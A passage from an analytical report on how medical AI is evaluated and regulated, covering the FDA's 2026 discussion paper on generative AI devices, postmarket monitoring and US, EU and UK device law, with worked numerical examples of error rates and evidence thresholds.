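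If the tool's output leads directly to the removal of an organ, the amount of evidence needed depends on the alternative. When a biopsy can confirm the diagnosis in time, operating on the tool's output alone would expose patients to an unnecessary risk. But if untreated patients die within days and no other test exists, a risk of up to 5% of a needless operation may well be worth accepting. Doctors should then record the result of every case, because another 60 without a serious error would halve that upper bound to 2.5%.

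## The FDA's proposal to assess AI as clinicians are assessed

Someone has to choose what error rate is tolerable and what alternative to compare a product with. In the United States that will often be the FDA, whose discussion paper of 18 August 2026 describes how it might do this for devices built on generative AI. The central idea is to assess these devices roughly as doctors are assessed, with examinations first, then practice under observation, then continued checks.

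The paper is not binding. The FDA calls it neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change in it, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that responses to the paper would inform future guidance, which could take years. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

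### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, and the other how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The consultancy Innolitics, which quotes the paper at length in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), describes four steps on the first axis:

1. Information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score
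2. Information that directs action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care
3. Action under a clinician's supervision
4. Fully autonomous action

The second axis runs from limited to severe harm. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on it. Advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high, even though the product only supplies information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

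The steps on the first axis have no sharp boundaries, and a maker cannot move its product to a lower step by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. It also matters who receives the output, because a patient may be less able than a doctor to notice wrong advice, and a generalist less able than a specialist. The law firm WSGR adds that a measurement that doesn't direct anyone to do anything can still be risky if its users can't check it.

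The grid ranks products by risk but does not specify how much evidence each one needs. Covington notes that the FDA has not said what it would expect in each region of the grid, how the regions relate to existing medical device classes, or which generative products count as devices.

### Ten elements to test before clinical use

The first stage of assessment, benchmarking, takes place away from patients. The FDA would test the deployed product, not the model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements, and testers would choose among them based on the intended use and its risk.

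| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Delay in sending a patient for urgent care, false reassurance |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, drift in long conversations, needless refusals |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and performance of the task | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
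| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain wording, empathy, encouragement of over-reliance |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of information |
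| Generalisability | Subgroups | Dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agentic products | Planning and using tools | Recognising a tool's error, stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

Several elements penalise errors in both directions. A chatbot that sent every patient to an emergency department would never miss an emergency, but it would fail on over-escalation, which means sending people to more urgent care than they need.

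Makers would set their methods and pass marks in advance, and the people judging the answers would be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. The FDA adds that the judge would have to be independent even if it were another language model. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, Garcia and Sidulova (2025) explain that such judges are attractive because evaluation has to be rigorous but also practical enough to keep up with development. However, formal independence does not remove shared biases, such as a preference for long answers.

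The FDA also asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep hidden sets of test questions, which would reduce contamination. Innolitics welcomes the idea of a common examination because reviewers could then compare products directly. According to WSGR, the FDA is also considering tests that a maker designs for its own product. These could fit the intended use better but would make products harder to compare.

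### Five ways to confirm performance, and what to compare it with

Because benchmarks may not show how a product performs in care, the FDA would follow them with clinical confirmation. Innolitics gives five approaches, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation on real patients' past inputs, with synthetic cases added where real ones are scarce
2. Shadow deployment, or a silent trial
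3. Consultations with trained actors who play patients
4. Clinicians' judgements of how the product handled real cases
5. A prospective study, which may be randomised

The FDA does not think every product needs the fifth. It also accepts that such studies may lack the measures of effectiveness normally used to set a sample size, and asks how makers should choose the size.

Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so testers need a reference to compare the device against. The paper suggests a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights reports that the test might then be whether the device does at least as well as that reference.

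A single clinician and a panel of clinicians set different standards for a device. Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority answer is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90). A device that is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than each clinician but less accurate than the panel.

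The median can also misrepresent ordinary care. Suppose five doctors see equal numbers of patients and miss 4, 5, 6, 10 and 25 of every 100 serious cases. The median doctor misses 6, but the average is 10. A device that misses 8 would fail against the median, even though replacing all five doctors with it would mean fewer missed cases. Neither the median nor the average shows that patients of the best three doctors would be worse off and patients of the other two better off.

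WSGR also describes comparing the device with what would happen without it: a clinician's unaided judgement, a delayed appointment with a specialist, or no care at all. This is the most useful comparison for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a product. The FDA also recognises that, for some uses, the comparison should assess the human-AI team rather than the device alone.

### The triage chatbot as an illustration

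The fictional triage chatbot tells patients to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. This advice directs action, so the chatbot belongs on the second of the four steps of independence. A conversation that opens with general facts about headaches can still end in an instruction. A mistaken "stay at home" could kill someone, and the patient has no good way to check it, so the chatbot belongs near the severe end of the other axis, close to the FDA's example of chest pain.

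The chatbot's maker would need to test most of the ten elements, especially recognising emergencies, gathering information and handling different dialects. The maker could leave out drug doses if the chatbot never gives any, and the agentic element if the chatbot cannot call the ambulance itself.

Clinical confirmation is harder. Past messages contain only what patients chose to write or their answers to someone else's questions. A silent trial has the same weakness, because the hidden chatbot can only read along while a nurse questions the patient, so its own questions go untested. Actors can answer its questions, but they have nothing at stake, and the trial by Bean and colleagues showed how much depends on what users do. The FDA's reasoning therefore seems to point to a prospective study with real patients, perhaps with a nurse checking each reply at first.

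Suppose the study covers 10,000 patients, 200 of them with emergencies, and finds the following.

| | Chatbot | Median triage nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 10 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Other patients sent to hospital | 980 of 9,800 | 490 of 9,800 |

The chatbot misses ten fewer emergencies than the nurse but sends 490 more people to hospital needlessly. It does better only if missing one emergency is worse than causing 49 needless journeys. Under the median-clinician standard, someone still has to make that judgement.

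### Whether the analogy with licensing holds

Others had already proposed treating medical AI somewhat like a clinician. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (*JAMA*, 2026) and an article by Patel and Blumenthal (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026). The FDA's proposal adapts the idea to device law, so a product would be authorised for a stated use rather than admitted to a profession. The FDA says the training and evaluation of physicians inspired its approach only "at a high level".

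The reasoning behind the analogy can be set out like this:

1. Nobody tests doctors on every case they may meet.
2. Examinations and supervised practice are nevertheless enough to let them treat patients.
3. Generative AI products resemble doctors in the respects that make this enough.
4. Therefore, examinations and supervised use can be enough for generative AI products.

The first premise is true, and it is enough to reject the demand that testers try every possible input. The second is true only because doctors also have colleagues who notice their mistakes, and courts and licensing boards that can act on them. Most of the problems are with the third premise.

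An examination tests only a sample of a doctor's knowledge, but examiners can infer a good deal from it because human abilities tend to be correlated. A doctor who can manage a complicated heart condition will almost certainly recognise a simple one. Models are less predictable. McCoy, an interviewee in *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026), speaks of their "fragile frontier", meaning that a model can excel at one test and fail badly at another. Luo and colleagues found models that did worse on the easiest exam questions than on slightly harder ones. A model may therefore need a broader examination than a doctor.

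Doctors also spend years treating patients while more experienced doctors watch. Testers can make up for some of the supervised practice a product lacks by giving it 100,000 written cases, more than any trainee could attempt, but those cases would all be of kinds the testers had thought to include. A supervisor on a ward sees how a trainee reacts when something unexpected happens, and can ask why.

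A doctor who harms a patient may lose her licence, and knowing this may make her more careful. A product has no licence or income to lose, but its maker has something to lose. Legislators could therefore fix this part of the analogy by making the maker responsible for harm, provided the maker can't pass that responsibility on to whoever used the product.

Copies of an AI product share the same faults, and this difference from clinicians is the hardest to repair. Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 2,000 patients a year, and each has a 1% chance in any year of picking up a dangerous habit. About ten doctors a year will do so, affecting about 20,000 patients, and the number of patients will rarely exceed 40,000. If one product serves the same two million patients, with a 1% chance each year that an update introduces an equally dangerous fault, the expected number affected is again 20,000 a year.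 But the fault would affect nobody in 99 years out of 100 and could affect all two million patients in the remaining year. Anyone who thinks a disaster of that size is worse than the same harm spread over a century has a reason to demand more of the product than of each doctor.

One advantage of shared faults is that a single correction can remove them everywhere, whereas someone would have to find and retrain all ten doctors. Releasing an update to a few hospitals first would also limit any damage it caused, a precaution that the analogy with licensing would not suggest.

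The third premise is therefore too weak to support the conclusion without further safeguards. The analogy with clinicians is a good reason to accept testing by sample, but the size and breadth of the sample must be based on evidence about AI products, not on what has worked for doctors.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, seems to reject licensing AI in the literal sense, since its answer to the title question of *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is "Not AI". In a separate statement, the AMA distinguishes AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. That distinction is hardest to maintain for a product like the autonomous prescriber. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and expect confusion between regulators,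 because US states, not the FDA, license doctors.

### Accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if its maker does more monitoring after release. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring. Makers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any important change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. Or makers could watch for drift, such as a change in the patients or in the underlying model.

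Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. A study before release covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Early studies can also bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics sells services to device makers and has argued for the change since 2024, so its support is unsurprising, but the point about versions is sound.

The main objection is that patients bear the extra uncertainty until monitoring resolves it, which may take a long time. Suppose the chatbot holds 40,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous reassurance in one of every 1,000, or 40 a month. Clinicians review 200 random conversations a month and recognise every dangerous reply they see. They have an 18% chance of seeing one in any given month. To have a 95% chance, they must review about 3,000 conversations, which takes 15 months. By then, 600 patients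 have received such a reply.

Choosing the sample better makes dangerous replies much easier to find. If they all occur in the 5% of conversations that mention certain warning signs, such as chest pain, reviewing 200 of those conversations gives a 98% chance of seeing one in the first month. But this works only for dangers the reviewers foresaw, and monitoring was attractive mainly because it was meant to catch unforeseen failures.

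Transcripts also don't show what happened to the patient afterwards. A patient who follows bad advice may end up in a different hospital, and the maker may never hear of it. Monitoring the chatbot would therefore have to include follow-up calls or links to hospital records. The FDA asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate them. Such an agent could read all 40,000 conversations, but it might wrongly judge a case safe because of the same mistaken answers that misled the chatbot.

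The exchange also depends on the monitoring taking place. Dreyer, a speaker at an advisory committee meeting summarised by the FDA, warned that many cleared AI devices still lack enough oversight in real use. He nevertheless wanted to move from purely comparative studies towards continuous validation, partly through registries that collect results from many hospitals. His warning is a reason for the FDA to accept less evidence for a product only once its monitoring is running, with a stated result that would stop its use. Even then, the exchange is much better suited to products whose errors are quick to spot and easy to reverse than to the chatbot.

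### Confidential files on foundation models

The proposed files on foundation models would be voluntary and confidential. A model's developer would send information straight to the FDA, and the maker of a medical product could refer to it with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the contents the FDA has in mind include where the training data came from, known failures in healthcare, results by subgroup and a commitment to give notice of updates.

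This would spare makers from having to supply facts that only the developer knows. The commitment on updates might be the most valuable part, because a maker that learns of a change in advance can repeat its tests before the new version reaches patients. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as other ways for makers to handle such changes.

Developers may have little reason to take part, as the FDA concedes when it asks what would make the files useful. Confidentiality could encourage them, but it would prevent a hospital choosing between two chatbots from reading about the failures developers had reported. The chatbots' makers might not be able to read about them either. Unless the FDA required makers to publish the relevant limitations, it would learn more about a product from the files than anyone else would.

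### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice conflicts. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, among others, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, drew on the views of device makers, model developers and health systems for *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes but says the FDA has given no consistent basis for placing a product on either. It agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make an instruction less directive, and asks for positive criteria with worked examples because two makers could otherwise describe similar products differently. It also fears that if requirements increase sharply from one region of the grid to the next, makers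 will design products to fall just within the less demanding region instead of making them safer.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer makers to show which tasks a product performs reliably, where it fails and what uncertainty remains. This is close to what this report calls a characterisation, and the FDA's plan to choose elements by intended use already partly achieves it. The disagreement would matter more if a maker whose product did well on a common examination no longer had to test it on its particular task.

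Third, the Chamber does not want the FDA to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it. A tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that tells them to change a dose today. The Chamber would look at whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, which is a better test than who the user is. The triage chatbot would still count as riskier under this test, because nobody reviews its advice before the patient receives it.

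Provider groups concentrated on responsibility. They want developers, not doctors, to answer for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This argument is persuasive for the model and the product, but less so for the human-AI team, because a developer can't easily see that the staff of one clinic have stopped reading the warnings. The FDA has left open how to divide the work, and Arnold & Porter list clinicians, hospitals and professional societies among those who might share the monitoring with makers.

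The AMA called for oversight in proportion to risk, to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. The FDA's grid is compatible with this principle, though people who accept the principle can still disagree about where a product belongs on the grid.

Device makers and doctors had already disagreed about whether the FDA needs a new approach. After the agency's 2024 meeting on generative AI, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers to regulate devices before and after release were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

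The National Health Council, which brings together US patient organisations, named transparency, consistent outcomes for patients and strong oversight as its concerns in comments on earlier draft guidance about AI devices. Transparency is hard to reconcile with confidential files on foundation models. The concern for consistent outcomes is a reason to want results for each group of patients before release, when monitoring has not yet produced any.

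## What the law requires in the United States, Europe and Britain

The FDA's proposal may take years to become guidance, and until then makers have to follow existing law. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, how that law applies depends heavily on the software's intended use. Software sold for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, while the same software sold for general wellness or office work usually isn't. The maker therefore takes the first regulatory decision by stating what the product is for.

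### American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class of risk and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question.

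A new type of device has no predicate, but if its risk is low or moderate, the maker can take the De Novo route. A device authorized this way can serve as the predicate for later ones. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. For both routes, the FDA needs reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, and premarket approval usually requires clinical studies to show this.

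The value of an equivalence finding depends on the predicate. Suppose the FDA authorises an X-ray tool that finds 80% of cases, and reviewers treat a difference of two percentage points as too small to matter. A second tool that finds 78% is equivalent to the first, a third that finds 76% is equivalent to the second, and the sixth finds only 70%. Reviewers can prevent this by also comparing new tools with earlier predicates. On the other two routes, they would have to ask directly whether a tool that finds 70% of cases does patients more good than harm. Still, the comparison avoids work that would teach little, such as a new trial for a fifth product that does a well-understood job in the same way as the other four.

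In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what AI device makers should submit, including subgroup results and monitoring plans. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the guidance was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months. Even final guidance would be a recommendation rather than a legal duty.

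A few products can reach patients before any review. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies are exempt from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Whether the FDA has cleared a language model

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. Three months earlier, the Californian company UpDoc (2026) had announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

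The public record shows a clearance for UpDoc on 23 December 2025. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) leaves open whether the announcement refers to this clearance or to a later one not yet published, and assumes the first only for discussion. The law firm Steptoe, in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, has no doubt that it refers to the December clearance.

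The cleared app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients can report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and software calculates the dose from rules their clinician has set. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names a "Conversation Service" but no language model.

Both statements could be true, because the FDA counts a device as generative only if generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*. Fixed rules calculate UpDoc's doses, so officials may regard the language model as a way of entering data, though this is a guess about their reasoning.

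Errors in data entry can be dangerous too. If a patient says her glucose is 115 and the app records 150, the fixed rules will calculate the wrong dose even though they are working correctly. Innolitics thinks the main risk from the language model is that it will fail to extract the right facts and pass them on, rather than that it will invent a dose.

The predicate, a dose calculator called d-Nav, offers little reassurance about this, because patients typed their readings on a keypad or sent them from a glucose meter. UpDoc's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), lists conversation among the key differences between the two products. The maker submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but "No clinical testing was performed." A randomised trial at Stanford had tested a voice-based system for managing insulin, which Innolitics regards as the product's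 clinical origin, but the clearance did not depend on that trial. The FDA classified the app under a regulation for lung-function calculators that also covers drug-dose calculators.

### Changes approved in advance

The same clearance included a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves such a plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

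UpDoc's plan allows it to add new insulins, raise the maximum dose that clinicians can set, accept data from other devices and offer more languages. The dosing logic must remain fixed, and the software must pass every automated test. Readings imported from a new source must match manually entered ones exactly. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

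This suits changes with a checkable right answer, such as converting units, but is harder to apply to a new language. The plan groups adding Spanish or Mandarin with changes to icons and page layout, which is reasonable for translated buttons. But if the language model also converses with patients in Spanish, it may extract facts less accurately than in English, much as the models in the Brazilian study diagnosed less accurately in Portuguese. The plan provides for further usability studies according to risk, but the maker would need to include enough Spanish speakers to detect a difference.

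### Decision support outside FDA review

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance it revised in January, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
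3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

In 2022 the FDA treated software that gave only one recommendation as a device. It now says it won't enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this a significant departure.

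The new policy could cover software that suggests one specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier treatment, and software that scores the future risk of a heart attack or stroke. Software that scores that risk for the next 24 hours would remain a device, because the doctor would have too little time to consider how it reached the score.

Of the fictional products, the X-ray tool fails the first condition, and the triage chatbot fails the third because it advises patients. The autonomous prescriber fails the third and fourth because no professional reviews its orders. The FDA also lists sepsis alerts as devices because they support urgent decisions.

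An FDA official said at the town hall recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that a language model can qualify if it gives a professional enough information to review. He added that the agency has no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show this. A maker that believes its product qualifies can ask the FDA for its view, but does not need permission to sell it.

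The fourth condition concerns the human-AI team, so a maker can't establish it by examining its software. A doctor may think she has reviewed the basis for a recommendation when she has only read a plausible paragraph that leaves out what affected the answer. Cooley finds the FDA's worry about over-reliance poorly supported, because the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Better evidence for that worry exists, including the experiment on AI advice to pathology experts. A similar experiment with the product's own users would be a good test of the fourth condition.

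### A disclosure rule about to end

Another federal rule covered many of the tools that the FDA does not review. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains, these include who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how its makers validated it, how well it performs and how they will maintain it. They also had to manage each tool's risks.

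The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has now finalised the removal of these AI disclosure duties, although it scaled back its wider proposal. The original proposal, summarised in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule removes only 14.

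The final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for some provisions that start on 1 January 2027. The duty to disclose will therefore end in a few weeks.

According to The Regulatory Review, ONC justified the removal by saying the disclosures had not been shown to be clinically useful. They were mainly useful to the hospital staff who compare products and check them after purchase, though ONC's reason may be fair for doctors at the bedside, who are unlikely to consult 31 facts before responding to an alert. The hospital staff will now have to ask each supplier separately, and a small hospital has little power to insist on an answer.

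The rule required makers to describe their validation but set no minimum standard, so a maker could disclose a weak test and still comply. Its removal matters most in combination with the January guidance, because in one year the federal government has let more tools avoid FDA review and ended the main requirement that makers tell hospitals how they tested their tools.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

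States license clinicians, so they also have some say over whether software may do a clinician's work. Utah has a programme under which it can relax particular state rules while a company tests a product. It had already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

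Supervision loosens in stages. The figures in the last column of the table come from the rule of three and assume that the reviewing physicians would notice every serious error and have found none.

| Patients | What physicians check | Error rate the clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | Above 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Every decision, afterwards | Above 0.6% |
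| After the 500th | A weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

A 3% limit may well be enough for creams that mostly risk irritating the skin, but it would be much too high for a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding. The totals are also weak evidence about small groups. Doctors advise against some acne creams in pregnancy, and if 2% of the patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include about ten. Even if all ten decisions were correct, the error rate for pregnant patients could still be more than one in four.

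In this case, state officials and the company have together chosen how much uncertainty patients should bear. Their decision is easy to inspect and criticise because the stages are public and the numbers explicit. But a state can't waive federal device law. An AI that prescribes without a professional reviewing each decision seems to fail the third and fourth of the FDA's conditions, so the company may also need the agency's permission, unless the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements.

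### Clinical evaluation and notified bodies in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every medical device. The maker must collect clinical data about the product, assess whether its benefits outweigh its risks and keep the assessment up to date after release. Article 61 requires the maker to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence, which must suit the device and its intended purpose.

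Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues explain in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* that European guidance on software divides the evidence into three parts. For the X-ray tool, valid clinical association means that the finding it detects on a film indicates the disease. Technical performance is how accurately and reliably the tool detects that finding. Clinical performance is whether patients benefit when people use the tool as intended. An accurate tool could still fail on clinical performance if nobody acted on its flags.

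Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, a private firm that national authorities have authorised to assess devices. The notified body reviews the maker's evidence and decides whether to certify the product. Makers choose their notified body and pay its fees. The FDA also charges fees, but an American maker can't choose a more lenient regulator instead.

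European law also requires less evidence to be made public. Makers must publish a summary of clinical evidence only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, so a European hospital may have to ask for evidence that an American one can at least partly read in an FDA summary.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess, or a safety component of such a device. The Act's main duties leave much to judgement.

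| Subject | What the maker has to do | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | How representative is sufficient |
| Accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | Which level is appropriate |
| Transparency | Explain the product's limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | When results by group are appropriate |
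| Oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the product, and alert them to over-reliance | Whether busy users will do so |

The third row could fill some of the gaps in subgroup reporting, but a maker can try to justify leaving such results out if it thinks they are inappropriate for its product.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them until 2 August 2028. The new date is 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Until the duties apply, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main check on how well such products work.

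### The CORE-MD score

CORE-MD, a European research consortium, has proposed a way to decide how much evidence a product needs before approval. The proposal, by Rademakers and colleagues, is to add up four grades, each from 1 to 3.

| Question | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clear is the link to the condition, and can people oversee the output? | Strong link, easy oversight | Moderate link, difficult oversight | Weak link, no oversight |
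| How widely have testers validated it? | Broadly, on outside data | Narrowly, on outside data | Only on data like the training data |
| How serious is the situation? | Not serious | Serious | Critical |
| What does the output do? | Informs | Drives a decision | Diagnoses or treats |

The total ranges from 4 to 12. Extensive clinical evaluation should come before approval if the last two grades add up to 5 or more, or if those two and the validation grade add up to 6 or more.

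Suppose the X-ray tool looks for a serious but not critical condition. If it clears films that no human reads, it scores 2 for seriousness and 3 for diagnosing, so it needs extensive evaluation however well it has been validated. If it only prompts a radiologist to look again, it scores 2 for both. With broad external validation, the three grades then add up to 5, and a less extensive evaluation could be enough. With narrow validation, they add up to 6, and the tool needs more evaluation. This gives makers a sensible incentive to test their product in more places first, because doing so can reduce what they have to do later.

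The score is less precise than it looks, because nothing shows that the step from "informs" to "drives" adds as much risk as the step from "serious" to "critical". Rademakers and colleagues concede that it may seem an oversimplification and want researchers to test it. The score has no official status, though the European Union funded the project, and it does not cover large language models. Under it, some lower-risk tools could also reach the market with evidence for patients in general but not for minority groups, provided users know that this evidence is missing.

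The score reflects a different view of human checking from the American exemption, which lets software avoid review partly because a professional can check its recommendations. Rademakers and colleagues argue that planning for a human to verify the output isn't enough to make a tool low-risk, because no rigorous methods yet exist to ensure that explanations help people recognise bad advice. The evidence from clinics and simulations favours their view.

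Two of the score's questions also come from international guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The FDA withdrew its guidance of that name on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, so regulators on either side of the Atlantic may now be starting to differ on how much evidence each level of risk requires.

### Britain

The MHRA does not review most medical devices before sale. Makers register their products with the agency, and private firms called approved bodies certify those in the higher risk classes. The MHRA investigates incidents and can have an unsafe product taken off the market. Great Britain still classifies devices according to an older European directive, so some software that needs certification by a notified body in the European Union falls into the lowest class in Britain, where its maker can certify it without outside review. British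 law also accepts many devices certified under the European system.

The AI Airlock, which ran the workshop on explaining OncoFlow, is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox. The MHRA uses it to work with a few makers and find out which existing rules are unclear or hard to apply. A product in the Airlock must still meet the ordinary legal requirements before it is sold.

In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. In a call for evidence that closed in February 2026, the commission asked whether the present rules are sufficient, how to keep patients safe as products change, and how to divide responsibility among makers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. In October 2026 American and British regulators were still developing rules better suited to generative products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye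 streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### What makers choose and what nobody examines

The United States, Europe and Britain set no general maximum error rate for medical AI. Makers propose the intended use, the test data and the level of performance they consider good enough. American makers also choose the predicate, the existing device theirs is compared with, and European makers choose the notified body, the organisation that reviews their device. A reviewer can reject a proposal, but the review is usually private, so patients rarely find out what error rate the reviewer accepted.

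The systems differ more in which products they cover. The table assumes that the FDA enforces its rules as its guidance describes.

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray tool | FDA review | Notified body |
| Sepsis alert | FDA review | Notified body |
| Antibiotic suggestion that a doctor can check | None, if it meets the FDA's conditions | Notified body |
| Triage chatbot sold for that purpose | FDA review | Notified body |
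| Model a hospital builds for its own patients | Often none | None, if the hospital meets certain conditions |
| General chatbot that people ask about symptoms | None | None as a medical device |

The third row shows the clearest difference. A European maker of the antibiotic software would have to persuade a notified body that its evidence was good enough, while an American maker could decide this for itself.

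Products that avoid review still have to obey other laws. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how American agencies divide the work. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about AI, and the agency that runs Medicare influences hospitals through payment and quality rules. But none of these agencies has authority over a product from development to daily use, and preventing false advertising does not establish how often a product misses an emergency.

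The last row probably covers the most people. A general chatbot does not go through medical review because its maker does not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, even if people use it for those purposes. Bean and colleagues gave members of the public models of this kind. A company that built one into a triage product would need permission in the United States and Europe.

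## Hospitals, professional bodies, clinicians and patients as judges

A regulator's permission to sell a medical product does not oblige a hospital to buy it, a doctor to act on its output or a patient to accept its risks. Any of them may still reject a product that the regulator was right to allow onto the market.

The FDA cannot settle in advance whether a particular hospital should use a model, or whether a doctor or patient should act on its output. Suppose it has cleared software that looks for signs of a weak heart muscle in an electrocardiogram, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital plans to run it on 10,000 primary care patients a year, 2% of whom have the condition. The software would flag 170 of the 200 patients with the condition and 980 of the 9,800 others, so the hospital would have to do 1,150 ultrasound scans to find 170 cases. If the hospital has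 room for only 500 extra scans, it has a good reason to refuse the software or use it on fewer patients. If it can do all the scans, a doctor may still rightly ignore a flag for a patient whose scan last month was normal, and a frail patient of 90 who would not want heart treatment may decline the scan.

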